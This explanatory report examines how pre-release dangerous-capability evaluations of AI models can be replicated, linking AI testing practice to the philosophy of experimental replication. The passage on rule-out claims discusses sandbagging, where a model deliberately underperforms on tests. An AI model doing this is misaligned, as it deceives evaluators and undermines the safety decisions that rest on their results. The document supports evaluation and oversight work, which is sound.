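# Replicating dangerous-capability evaluations before AI models are released

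## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what counts as replicating one?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run these tests, usually before release, on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The tests mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous activity such as AI research without human direction. Several large developers have published safety frameworks that name capability levels and the safeguards each level requires. A threshold claim is a statement that a model has or has not reached a level that requires stronger safeguards.

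The developer's own staff typically design the test, run it, score it and draw the conclusion. Replication, loosely speaking, means repeating some of that work to see whether the conclusion holds. What a replication can establish depends on how much of the work is repeated and who repeats it.

### One evaluation, from threat to release

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) summarize dangerous-capability evaluation in four steps: work out how a system could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for that harm, try to get the model to do them, and act if it succeeds. For example, a developer might want to know whether its new model would let criminals with modest skills break into company networks.

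The developer first chooses a threat. Security specialists tell it that such criminals mostly get stuck at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so it decides to test that skill. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, calls this a bottleneck assessment. The guide also describes relative assessments, which compare a new model with one already judged safe enough, and threat simulations, which play through a large part of an attack. A simulation may be an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. A second team that wants to check the developer's claim has to keep the same threat, because a test designed around state intelligence services instead of petty criminals would check a different claim.

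Testing the model on real companies would be irresponsible, so the developer writes 40 "capture the flag" tasks. Each hides a string of text on a sealed practice computer, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and finds the string. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it uses this format extensively. One advantage is that a program can do the scoring. An exact repeat needs the same 40 tasks and the same software versions on the practice computers. A second team could also write new tasks that test the same skill.

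Next the developer picks a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model. Our developer picks one from five weeks before release, in a "helpful-only" variant without the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Real evaluations can use several checkpoints. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports that it ran automated chemical and biological tests on several checkpoints and published the highest score on each test. It ran the slower expert sessions and uplift trials on a helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint, which it inferred from automated scores was comparable to the final model. To repeat those sessions and trials exactly, a second team would need access to that earlier checkpoint rather than the public model.

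Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to draw out the best performance a model can give. Here the developer supplies a command line, refines its instructions on ten practice tasks outside the 40, and allows ten attempts per task. AISI keeps the two sets of tasks apart because refining the instructions on the 40 could inflate the score. The number of attempts can also change the result considerably. If the model solves a task one time in ten, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, but only 27% in three. A second team that allowed only three attempts would therefore find the model less capable, even if the team made no mistakes.

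The harness is the software that presents the tasks to the model, manages its tools and memory, enforces time limits, handles errors, and records its answers. A second team can reuse the developer's harness or rebuild it from the written description, and these are quite different checks.

Scoring is harder when the developer gives credit for partial progress and has another AI model grade the attempts against a rubric than when the answer is a hidden string. AISI calibrates its automatic graders against human experts for this reason. A second team needs to know the rubric, the grading model and the grader's instructions; otherwise it will measure something slightly different. Scorers can also fail. Anthropic dropped a set of computational biology tasks from the Mythos Preview card over concerns about the task specifications and the scorer, though it says those tasks had carried little weight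 in earlier releases.

The model captures 12 of the 40 flags, or 30%. The developer had announced in advance that 50% would count as reaching the dangerous level, so it makes the threshold claim that the model is below that level and releases it with ordinary safeguards. A second team may accept the 30% score but dispute where the developer set the threshold. AISI says it is working towards thresholds with results defined in advance, and real decisions draw on more than one number. When Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it cited both better scores on stand-in tasks and outside testers who found the model qualitatively different from any they had tried.

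### Four kinds of checking

The least demanding check is a reanalysis, which means recomputing or rescoring a result from the original records, with no new runs. In the example, the second team would ask for the records of all 400 attempts. It might find that the scorer had rejected three correct flags because of a stray space, so the score should have been 15.

A direct replication runs the same evaluation again, with the same checkpoint, tasks and procedure. Suppose the model captures 13 flags in 400 new attempts. The original low score is then less likely to be due to chance. But if a fault in the developer's harness cuts off every attempt after ten minutes, when the protocol allows an hour, a team that reuses the harness will reproduce the fault along with the score. The team has a good chance of noticing the fault if it builds its own harness from the protocol, because its score will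 probably differ from the developer's.

An indirect replication, which psychologists call a conceptual replication, tests the same claim with a different evaluation. The second team might build a simulated company network and have the model attempt a whole intrusion, or run an uplift trial with novices. If the model failed to complete the intrusion or to help the novices, that would support the developer's claim in a way that more runs of the 40 tasks could not. If it succeeded, that would undermine the claim, even if the original score of 12 out of 40 was accurate.

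An independent replication is a direct or indirect replication run by people the developer does not control. A second group inside the company can carry out a flawless direct replication and may catch many problems. But that replication is not independent, because the group works for the same employer and faces the same release date as the first.

Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, classified publications from many fields and found some that use the words interchangeably and two camps that use them in opposite senses. For one camp, to reproduce a result is to regenerate it from the original data and code, and to replicate it is to reach the same finding with new data. The other camp swaps the definitions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computer scientists' professional society, has used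 both conventions. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) exchanged its definitions of "Results Reproduced" and "Results Replicated", so what either badge means depends on whether ACM awarded it before or after May 2020.

AI evaluations fit these schemes badly because rerunning the original code on the original tasks produces new answers from the model, so the materials are the same but the data are new. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines a replication as a study that collects its own data on the same question, so a second team's rerun of the 40 tasks arguably counts as one. ACM's current wording would make it a reproduction, since the team used the original materials. Barba advises always defining one's terms. From here on, this report uses the four definitions above and does not use "reproducible" or "replicable" as technical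 terms.

Indirect replication is the most contestable of the four. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), a survey of definitions, finds that nearly all of them involve repeating an experiment with the same or a similar procedure, and lists indirect replication among the few exceptions. Philosophers disagree about whether it counts as replication. This report includes it because a release decision rests on the claim drawn from the score, and that claim can be wrong even when the score is reproduced.

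### External evaluations and audits

Testing by an outside organisation often does not count as replicating the original result, because the outsiders may have used different tasks, a different checkpoint or weaker elicitation.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine the developer's own work, from robustness assessments, which test the model's safety with methods the assessor chooses. (It also covers supplementation, in which outsiders contribute expertise or labor to the developer's team.) Confirmatory assessments may include what the Forum calls replication testing, which means running key evaluations again, ideally with identical prompts and scoring. This is direct replication or close to it, since the Forum allows for a "near-identical" model version. The Forum concedes that even this much access and documentation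 is often hard to arrange. The guide describes the practice of the firms being assessed and sets no standard, so it is better evidence of what they consider feasible than of what an outsider should demand.

A robustness assessment counts as an indirect replication only if it tests the same claim. Many do not, and the Forum lists as an advantage that such work can explore new ground instead of accidentally repeating known results. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a case that probably qualifies. Anthropic judges the model well below its human engineers at automated AI research and reports that external testing by METR, a non-profit evaluator, was consistent with this conclusion. The Forum describes METR's task suites as distinct from those that developers typically use. METR's testing therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but leaves open whether anyone else would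 obtain Anthropic's scores.

Results that disagree are harder to interpret. Suppose an outside team tests the invented developer's model on 25 tasks of its own and the model solves 15 of them, or 60%. The outside score may be higher because the team's tasks were easier, its checkpoint was newer, or its prompts were better. We can't tell which from the two scores alone, and a low outside score would be just as ambiguous. Weak elicitation is a real possibility given the conditions testers work under. UK AISI plans one to two weeks for a standard round of testing before release, and it has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models that are available earlier and sufficiently similar to the final one. AISI says that how to define "sufficiently similar" is an open scientific question.

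An audit of documents is not a replication either. The Frontier Model Forum classes two kinds of audit as confirmation: methodology review, in which experts judge whether a test measures what it claims to, and holistic review, in which they follow the reasoning from evidence to safety conclusion. Both can find faults that a rerun would miss. An auditor might well object that capture-the-flag puzzles have little to do with real intrusions, a problem that rerunning the puzzles would not reveal. But the Forum acknowledges that methodology review cannot catch implementation errors that appear only when somebody runs the test. In the example, the protocol allows an hour per attempt but the software allows ten minutes, and an auditor who reads only the protocol would miss the difference.

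### From a low score to "the model cannot do this"

People take a rule-in result to show that a model has a dangerous capability, and a rule-out result to show that it lacks that capability. The invented developer treated its 12 flags out of 40 as a rule-out result. The terms come from developers, and Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for example, has a section of "rule-out evaluations" for its ASL-4 level. Anthropic says it has put less emphasis on the two words since revising its policy in February 2026, but the revised policy still requires it to address whether a model has crossed its thresholds.

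Rule-in results need fewer assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a completed task conclusively establishes a lower bound on what a system can do. This is nearly right, but it assumes that the scorer is correct and that the answer had not leaked to the model beforehand. It is also uncertain how far success on a practice machine carries over to a real network. Still, a checker can examine the successful attempt to see what happened.

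A rule-out result has no such attempt to inspect, and the inference takes more steps. *Declare and Justify* sets out three assumptions behind it.

- **Elicitation.** This takes the developer from "the model did not do the tasks" to "it cannot do them". The testers must have drawn out all the ability that matters.
- **Proxy validity.** This leads from "it cannot do the tasks" to "it cannot do the dangerous thing". Success at the stand-in must be necessary for success at the real attack. If criminals can get into a company with well-written phishing emails, a model that is hopeless at exploiting software flaws may still be all they need.
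- **Threat coverage.** The developer must have considered every relevant route to harm, including routes that have nothing to do with breaking into networks.

Barnett and Thiergart call their list non-exhaustive, and the example needs one more item. The model solved 12 tasks, so the developer is claiming that solving 30% of the tasks is harmless and solving 50% would not be, and that claim needs its own argument.

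Replicating an evaluation with the same elicitation methods can repeat its underestimate of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of memory error) in the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then put new software around the same model, and the figure rose to 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. The model is old and the class of flaw is narrow, so the jump may not be as large for current systems, but the lesson for replication still applies. A faithful rerun of the original test would have produced a score near 5% every time, and a reader could have mistaken that consistency for proof that the model lacked the capability.

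How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. For misuse, testers need to do at least as well as the attackers they have in mind, and helpful-only models and fine-tuning give them an advantage. For harm that a model might initiate itself, Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers must come close to the limit of what the model can do, and they see no current way to justify claiming to have done so. One reason is that a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves, in a formal setting, that a system able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability being tested. Concluding from behaviour alone that a system lacks an ability therefore requires assuming that it is cooperating. The theorem shows that such behaviour is possible, but doesn't estimate how often it occurs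 in real models.

Developers sometimes shorten the inference by making other assumptions. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to conclude that a model was below its threshold for autonomous AI research if the model lacked an easier ability that should appear sooner. This works only if the easier ability does appear first, which Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can currently justify rigorously. Developers can also infer that a model is below a threshold because a more capable model is. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests, and Opus 5.5 as below the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for autonomy. Any error in the Opus result would then carry over to the conclusion about Sonnet, and even a perfect replication of Sonnet's own scores would not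 reveal it.

Direct replication therefore checks the number on which a rule-out claim is based, but it doesn't test any of the three listed assumptions. To test elicitation, a team has to depart from the original procedure deliberately, using better tools or a larger budget. To test proxy validity, it needs different tasks, or people attempting something closer to the real activity. Any rerun is unlikely to help with threat coverage, and a better check is probably to have a specialist look for a route the developer missed.

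## How does the philosophy of experiment classify experiments and their replication?

The philosopher Hans Radder argued in 1996 that saying good experiments are reproducible has no clear meaning until someone answers the question "reproducibility of what and by whom?" An experiment involves actions, a theory of what those actions measure, and a result, and a second team can reproduce one of these without the others.

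Radder distinguishes three kinds of reproducibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* explains with examples. First, a second team may reproduce only the actions. Two people can measure an object's mass in the same way even if one thinks of mass as Newton defined it and the other as Einstein did. Second, the team may reproduce the experiment under a fixed description. A psychologist might place a child among children instructed to answer a question wrongly, then do the same with adults, and describe both as tests of whether people conform to their peers. Third, the team may reproduce only the result, as when different kinds of thermometer give the same boiling point for a liquid. The encyclopedia raises two difficulties. Radder grants that no two sets of actions are identical but doesn't specify how alike they must be, and the conformity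 example looks much like ordinary generalisation to a new population.

Who repeats an experiment matters because some errors belong to a particular team or laboratory. Stefan Schmidt, whose account of replication is influential in psychology, lists five purposes: ruling out chance, ruling out a flaw in the set-up, ruling out fraud, generalising to new populations, and testing the underlying hypothesis. Each purpose requires different changes to the experiment. To check for chance, experimenters should recruit new participants and change nothing else, which the original team can do. To check for fraud, they should change the context, including the experimenter.

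### Six types of research

In *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, Leonelli (2018) argues that the answer to Radder's question depends on the kind of research. She sorts research by how much investigators control the environment and how heavily they rely on statistics to draw conclusions.

| Type of research | Examples | Control over environment | Reliance on statistics | Sense of reproducibility that fits |
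| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software development | Computer engineering, informatics | Total | High | Computational: rerunning the analysis on the original data gives identical output |
| Standardised experiments | Environmental safety checks, clinical trials | Very high | High | Direct: repeated runs of one experiment agree |
| Semi-standardised experiments | Experimental psychology, behavioural economics, research on model organisms | Limited | Variable | Scoping: differences in results identify relevant variation. Indirect: the same results from different experiments. Hypothetical: results that earlier findings imply |
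| Non-standard experiments and research on rare, perishable or inaccessible materials | Research on newly studied organisms, archaeology, palaeontology | Low | Low | Reproducible expertise: any skilled experimenter with the same methods and materials would produce similar results |
| Non-experimental case description | Medical case reports, some ethnography across several sites | None | Low | Reproducible observation: any skilled observer would pick out similar patterns |
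| Participant observation | Anthropological fieldwork, ethology | None | None | None: different observers should produce different data and interpretations |

The first two rows correspond to reanalysis and direct replication as defined earlier. Even in a clinical trial, where protocols are strict, researchers expect only strongly similar data and the same patterns from two runs, not an exact match. They use statistics to judge whether the results are similar enough.

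In the third row, experimenters control much of the set-up, but not every important part. For example, biologists have bred laboratory mice and other model organisms to fixed standards for decades, but the animals still respond to small changes in food, lighting and temperature. Leonelli distinguishes indirect reproducibility, which is getting the same result from a different experiment, from hypothetical reproducibility, which is confirming a prediction based on the earlier finding. Indirect replication as defined earlier covers both, provided the second experiment tests the original claim.

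Reproducible expertise matters when researchers can't repeat a study on the same material. An archaeologist can't excavate the same find twice, and a laboratory that uses up a stored tissue sample can't test it again. Leonelli argues that in such cases we rely on the investigators' skill: we trust the result if we believe another competent person, working on the same material at that time and place, would have found something similar. Scientists support that belief by, for example, vetting who gets access to the material, comparing samples, and sharing sites where they can check each other's work. The weakness is that the belief concerns an investigation that never happened, so researchers can test it only partly. They can give two radiologists the same scan and compare their readings, for example, but agreement between the two is little evidence that the technician took the scan properly.

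Participant observation does not have this requirement at all. An anthropologist who lives with a community expects that a colleague would notice different things, so she reports her own circumstances and commitments in enough detail for readers to judge how these shaped her account.

Leonelli does not intend the list to be exhaustive, and a single study can fall into several rows. For instance, the statistical analysis of a drug trial may be fully computationally reproducible, while the doctors' reading of the patients' X-rays depends on skilled observation. It is probably best to classify each part of a study separately.

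### When a different result is useful

For researchers interested in scoping reproducibility, a failed replication can be more useful than a successful one. Suppose one laboratory finds that a drug shrinks tumours in mice, and a second follows the same protocol and finds no shrinkage. A researcher seeking direct reproducibility would count this as a failure. A researcher interested in scope would ask what differed between the laboratories, and might discover that the second kept its lights on longer at night. The two results together would then be more informative than two successes, because they would reveal a condition on which the effect depends, which doctors would want to know before giving the drug to anyone.

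This conclusion needs two further steps. First, each laboratory has to repeat its own experiment and get a stable answer to show that the difference between their results is real, because small experiments vary by chance and the second laboratory may have got the dose wrong. Scoping therefore relies on some direct replication. Second, somebody has to test the suspected cause. If the effect appears when the second laboratory shortens its lighting period and disappears when it lengthens the period again, lighting is a good explanation. Without that test, the first laboratory could explain away any failed replication, since it could always find some difference between the two experiments to blame.

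Leonelli complains that scientists often do not record the details this work requires. She cites a report in *Nature* that researchers rarely describe their animals' food, bedding or exposure to light, although much research shows that these affect the animals' biology. Pressure to produce a protocol that any laboratory can follow may make this worse, because it encourages authors to leave out details peculiar to their own laboratory.

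### Exploratory and hypothesis-testing experiments

A hypothesis-testing experiment tests whether a prediction holds. In an exploratory experiment, researchers vary the conditions to find out which of them matter, often before anyone has a theory that yields a prediction. Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian brought the term "exploratory experimentation" into the philosophy of science in the 1990s. The distinction affects how to interpret a careful replication that gives a different result. The result is some evidence against the hypothesis if the original experiment tested one, but if the original was exploratory, it is another observation about the conditions under which the effect occurs.

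The distinction concerns an experiment's purpose, so it does not line up with the categories in Leonelli's table. *The role of replication studies in theory building* (Irvine, 2021) gives the example of Henri Victor Regnault, drawing on the historian Hasok Chang. In the 1840s, when scientists still disagreed about how to define temperature, Regnault tested which type of thermometer gave the most consistent readings under similar conditions. He found that air thermometers were more consistent than mercury ones. A thermometer's glass expands when heated, which disturbs the reading, but air expands so much more than glass that the disturbance hardly matters. Regnault's work was tightly controlled, but one can still reasonably call it exploratory because he had no settled theory from which to work out the right reading. He also recognised that agreement among air thermometers did not prove that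 they measured temperature accurately.

Irvine thinks much of psychology is in a similar position. She argues that psychologists should treat attempted replications as exploratory studies because a convincing replication requires more theory than they usually have. Even a direct replication has to produce the same psychological conditions as the original, and reusing the same materials may not do that. For example, critics of the Many Labs projects, which repeated well-known psychology experiments at many sites, asked whether people still rate "lots of work-related travel" as a neutral feature of a parent. If attitudes have changed, the same questionnaire no longer creates the same psychological conditions. A replication that uses new methods needs even more theory, because the researcher has to know what else causes the phenomenon and what else it affects.

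This seems right about the difficulty, though it sets a rather high standard. Irvine herself says the theory need only be plausible and fairly well worked out. A researcher who knows only that a result came from 40 students can learn something by testing 400 more, even if the theory is poorly developed. A team whose prediction fails can also always say afterwards that its experiment was exploratory, so that label is informative only if the team chose it before seeing the result.

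### Is a changed experiment still a replication?

Machery (2020), in *What Is a Replication?*, thinks the distinction between direct and conceptual replication is a mistake. In his alternative, the resampling account, every experiment has four components: the units studied (usually people, in psychology), the treatments they receive, the measurements, and the setting. Following statisticians, he classifies each component as a random or a fixed factor. A component is a random factor if the experimenters treat the cases they used as a sample from a larger population, and a fixed factor if they care only about those cases. In a trial of one drug, the patients are normally a random factor and the drug is a fixed one. For Machery, a replication is an experiment that draws a new sample for one or more of the random factors. If the experimenters change a fixed factor or sample from a different population,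 they have run an extension.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995), for example, gave 60 people probability problems drawn from a set of 15, each written in four formats. People did much better when the problems stated frequencies. The experimenters wanted to draw conclusions about people and probability problems in general, so both were random factors. A second team could recruit 60 new people or write 15 new problems. Psychologists would probably call the first a direct replication and the second a conceptual one, but on Machery's account the team would be doing the same kind of thing in both cases. He therefore considers the notion of conceptual replication confused and wants to dissolve the dispute over which type is better.

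He also limits replication to assessing reliability, meaning how often the experiment would produce the same result if repeated. Whether the result supports the experimenters' conclusion is a question of validity, and answering it requires extensions.

Matarese (2022) opposes the proposal in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, but acknowledges that it could reshape the debate in psychology if it were correct. In *Discussion* (2021), Fletcher, Jones and Rothman object that its account of the functions and types of replication hardly differs from one already in the literature, and that it misdescribes how random sampling relates to generalisation. The second objection is understandable, since psychologists often test whichever students volunteer, and any case for applying the result to other people has to rest on more than the sampling.

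Philosophers who defend conceptual replication also object that the population from which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage sampled has no clear boundary, because nobody has a list of all probability problems. If a second team's idea of the population differs even slightly from the first team's, its experiment becomes an extension, so on a strict reading there may be hardly any replications. Machery accepts that the boundaries are vague and asks researchers to state their populations more explicitly. That would help, but it can't make the boundaries exact, so the account presumably has to tolerate small differences.

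The same defenders want to keep conceptual replication for experiments that test one theoretical idea with quite different materials. In a well-known study, experimenters who believed that some rats were "maze bright" and others "maze dull" recorded faster times for the supposedly bright ones, although the rats did not differ. Schmidt suggests another test of the same idea, in which experimenters measure the heart rates of volunteers who they wrongly believe have taken caffeine. If the experimenters recorded raised heart rates that weren't there, the defenders would say that the experiment had replicated the expectation effect. They doubt that anyone could show the effect to be a single phenomenon unless the second experiment counts as a replication of the first.

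That last step is doubtful, because two experiments can support the same claim without either being a replication. Observations of starlight bending near the sun and of Mercury's orbit both support general relativity, and nobody thinks that one replicates the other. The defenders accept the example but reply that no gradual series of modified experiments connects those two observations, whereas one does connect the rats with the caffeine. This makes the boundary depend on theoretical judgement, which is the vagueness that Machery wanted to remove.

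Much of this dispute is about words, but it has one practical consequence. If new runs of the rat experiment fail to show the effect, that counts directly against the original result, but if the caffeine experiment fails, the rat result may still be sound and the effect may just be narrower than psychologists thought. Machery's distinction separates these two conclusions, and one can accept it and still call both experiments replications. Neither choice of terms settles which experiment to run. This is Fletcher and colleagues' third complaint. They see a deeper disagreement behind the argument about direct and conceptual replication, over values and how science should distribute its resources, and they think Machery overlooks it.

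### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Feest (2019) offers a more radical criticism in *Why Replication Is Overrated*. She observes that no experiment repeats another exactly, if only because it happens later, so a replicator has to decide which features matter. These decisions depend on assumptions that experimenters seldom state and that may be wrong, such as the assumption that room temperature is irrelevant.

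Feest's main example is the "Mozart effect". In 1993 Frances Rauscher and two colleagues reported that people did better at spatial reasoning after listening to a Mozart sonata for two pianos. The sonata is also upbeat and in a major key. If the relevant feature is the key, or the good mood that upbeat music produces, then "Mozart effect" is the wrong description, and experimenters will fail to control for the things that matter. Feest calls this the problem of conceptual scope. It is a kind of systematic error, which pushes every run in the same direction. Playing the sonata to new groups of listeners can show that the first result was not a fluke, but it can't show which feature of the music was responsible.

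Feest argues that trying to settle this with a conceptual replication, such as one using another piece by Mozart or another test of spatial reasoning, begs the question. To compare the two experiments, one must already assume that both tests measure the same ability, which is part of what the research is supposed to establish. Other researchers used different tests and found no effect. Rauscher then conceded that the effect was confined to the kind of spatial reasoning measured by her test, which came from the Stanford-Binet intelligence scale. Critics suggested that mood explained the effect. Feest considers the effect largely debunked, but she thinks the argument over it was productive, describing it as an exploration of possible systematic errors rather than a series of replications.

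Defenders of replication have three answers. First, an experiment can rely on an assumption without assuming its own conclusion, because the experiment can still fail. If psychologists announce in advance that a second test should show the effect, and it doesn't, they learn that something in their understanding was wrong. Second, surprising failures are one of the main ways scientists discover systematic errors. Third, scientists need some stable results to work from when they investigate systematic errors.

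The third answer is the strongest. A psychologist who wants to know whether the major key matters would play the same piece in a minor key and see whether the effect disappears. If the effect appears only now and then with the major key, its absence with the minor key is little evidence that the key matters. The first answer succeeds only in part. Announcing the test in advance prevents the experimenters from deciding afterwards what counts as success, but if the test fails, they still can't tell whether the effect is unreal or the new test measures something else. Feest's point about conceptual scope therefore still holds, but her conclusion that replication is overrated depends on how highly people rated it to begin with. She accepts that direct replication can uncover bad statistics, and she limits her argument to the kind of psychology she discusses.

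Despite her argument, agreement between different methods is still some evidence for a result. Irvine attributes the usual reasoning to the philosopher James Woodward. Methods that each mismeasure something in a different way are unlikely to give the same wrong answer, so their agreement is a reason to trust the answer. But the methods have to be causally independent, and counting the differences between two experiments doesn't establish that, because a team can change the participants, the materials and the room but keep the feature that causes the error.

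### The experimenter's regress

Scientists can struggle to tell whether a replication was done properly. The sociologist Harry Collins encountered this problem while studying physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. Joseph Weber had built large metal bars that were supposed to resonate when a wave passed, and he reported signals that other physicists could not find. *The Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1975) points out that a scientist in Weber's position can always answer that the second experiment was badly done. Experimenting is a skill, and the only direct sign that someone has exercised it properly is that they get the right result. Physicists therefore cannot tell whether a detector is good until they know whether the waves are there, which is what they disagree about and need the detector to settle. Collins later named this circle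 the experimenter's regress.

The regress is a problem when an experiment has no independent sign of success. The case studies in Collins's *Changing Order* (1985) include the copying of a type of laser, which does have such a sign, because a physicist who builds a laser can see whether it produces a beam.

The obvious way out of the regress is to calibrate the bar by striking it with an electrostatic pulse of known strength and checking that it responds. Collins replies that this need not have settled the matter, because someone could dispute whether such a pulse resembles a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had refused to accept the calibration. Logically, he could have, but he would have needed to give his colleagues a physical reason why a bar that registers pulses should miss waves, and they could have judged how good the reason was. Zuppone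 argues similarly, in a thesis against Collins, that scientific grounds can resolve such controversies and that theoretical knowledge offers a way out of the regress.

These replies do not refute Collins's more modest claim. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2016), Collins says his original argument was that replication "on its own" could not prove whether a claimed phenomenon was real. His critics rely on additional evidence from calibration and theory. So when a replication fails and the two teams blame each other, another attempt of the same kind will probably not settle the dispute. Testing both teams' equipment on a case with an agreed answer is more likely to settle it.

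### What success and failure prove

Norton (2015), in *Replicability of Experiment*, denies that any general principle links replication to truth. A result can stay credible after a replication fails or remain incredible after one succeeds. He argues that what a replication shows depends on background facts about the particular case. Those facts often make replication a good guide, which has given people the impression of a universal rule.

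In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm published an experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their choices and beliefs conflict. Laboratories reproduced its statistical effect many times over several decades before critics identified a design flaw that every repetition had shared. Conversely, a project to replicate findings in cancer biology failed to reproduce the key finding of at least one paper, though several other laboratories had already used and extended the paper's results. Those laboratories' work doesn't prove the original finding correct, but it is a good reason to examine the replication as well as the original.

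Norton's argument does not justify setting aside a failed replication whenever the original seems credible, since the original's credibility is often in dispute. In 2011 a leading peer-reviewed journal published experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem that appeared to show extrasensory perception. Three independent replications failed. Background facts already provided most of the case for doubting Bem's result, but the failures still mattered because they removed the only evidence for it. Four journals rejected the replications for lack of novelty before another published them.

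A reply to Norton, *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction*, points out that scientists also use replication to decide which background facts to rely on. A physicist trusts a thermometer partly because thermometers of that type have agreed with each other many times. The point is fair, and Norton could accept most of it, since he objects to treating replication as a universal rule of logic. In practice, his argument implies that experimenters should ask, before repeating an experiment, which errors could have produced the result and whether the repeat would be free of them. Brehm's successors had a stable effect and would have gained more from examining the design than from repeating the experiment again.

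Collins and Leonelli disagree about whether replication should remain the ideal. Collins argued in *Changing Order* that scientists never replicate the vast majority of experiments. He still holds that they must treat replication as the fundamental way to show that results are secure, because science consists in "having the right aspirations even if they cannot be fulfilled". Leonelli quotes these words in order to reject them. She thinks that such an ideal ends up separating good science from bad by a standard that suits only some fields, and that funders who enforce it push researchers to neglect variation and local detail.

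Her objection is convincing for archaeology or fieldwork, where another run is impossible and careful records are more useful, but it is much weaker for a clinical trial, where the procedure is fixed and a second team can repeat it. Even psychologists who see little value in direct replication for basic research make an exception when the aim is to show that a specific treatment works, or when a policy may depend on the result.

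## How standardised are the evaluations used today, and which class does each belong to?

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, and it usually reports several kinds of evaluation. The chemical and biological part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and several automated evaluations. A second team with access to the model could probably rerun the automated tests within days. It would have to recruit new people for the trials and the red-teaming, and they would behave differently from the first group.

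Most published evaluations follow one of five designs, and UK AISI described the first four in 2024. The last column of the table shows which class in Leonelli's typology has the sense of reproducibility that best fits each design. Leonelli doesn't discuss AI evaluations, and no published source seems to have applied her typology to them, so the matching is this report's own.

| Design | Usually fixed | Varies between teams | Cost of repeating | Closest class |
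| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated question sets | Questions, answer key or rubric | Prompts, sampling settings, grader | Days | Standardised experiments |
| Agent tasks in simulated environments | Tasks, target computers, scoring rule | Harness, tools, computing budget | Days, plus engineering time | Semi-standardised experiments |
| Expert red-teaming | Scenario or goal, rating scale | Experts and the questions they ask | Weeks of specialists' time | Non-standard experiments |
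| Uplift trials | Tasks, groups, success criteria, analysis | Participants, their skill with AI, the models on offer | Days to more than a year; nearly $2 million for the largest | Semi-standardised experiments |
| Investigations of one behaviour or incident | Little beyond the surviving records | Questions, evidence, reconstruction | Pennies per run for some behaviours; unpredictable for incidents | Case description, or semi-standardised experiments |

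### Automated question sets

In an automated question set, every model answers the same questions, and a program or another AI model grades the answers. One such set in the Mythos Preview card is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical problems in virology. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on VCT, level with or slightly above earlier models, according to the *Section 2* page of an unofficial online guide to the card.

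If a second team only recomputed that score from saved answers, it should get an identical number, and Leonelli's class of software development would fit. A new run should produce a similar score but not necessarily an identical one, because models usually generate answers with some randomness. Researchers expect the same of two runs of a clinical trial, so question sets belong with standardised experiments, provided the second team knows the prompts, the sampling settings and the grader as well as the questions.

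A team repeating an evaluation often doesn't know the original conditions. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 review in which only 14% of repeated scores matched the originals exactly, often because the original conditions were underspecified. Exact agreement is a strict test, though, and the figure doesn't measure how far the other scores were from the originals.

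Rerunning a question set is quick. UK AISI says automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Writing the questions is expensive. METR (2026) puts the cost at about $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. It also observes that models now beat most benchmarks within months, so developers often need new ones.

Benchmarks are the easiest evaluation design to replicate, but they have become less useful for ruling out dangerous biology capabilities. According to METR, companies could until recently cite below-expert scores on biology benchmarks as partial evidence that a model was safe. Models now outperform experts on most of those benchmarks. A second team could reproduce such a high score perfectly and still not know whether the model would help anyone in a laboratory. Developers therefore have to rely more on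 designs that are harder to replicate.

### Agent tasks in simulated environments

In an agent task, the model works through a series of steps using tools such as a command line. Examples include capture-the-flag tasks and whole simulated networks, such as UK AISI's cyber ranges. Two teams can use the same tasks, target computers and scoring rule, but they often use different harnesses, which can change the score.

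Agent tasks are therefore semi-standardised, like research on laboratory mice, where results still depend on details such as bedding. When two teams get different scores with the same model, finding out which setting caused the difference is usually the most useful response.

Harness settings are text that can be copied exactly, so two teams with identical software can run a standardised test of whether a model scores 30% with a particular harness. But a threshold claim is about what an attacker could do with the model, and an attacker may build a better harness. The developer's harness is therefore only one of many sets of conditions relevant to that claim.

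Sometimes even the tasks differ between developers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares models on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, with a footnote stating that "each lab's scores are based on unique tasks". A gap between two developers' scores could therefore reflect harder tasks instead of a weaker model.

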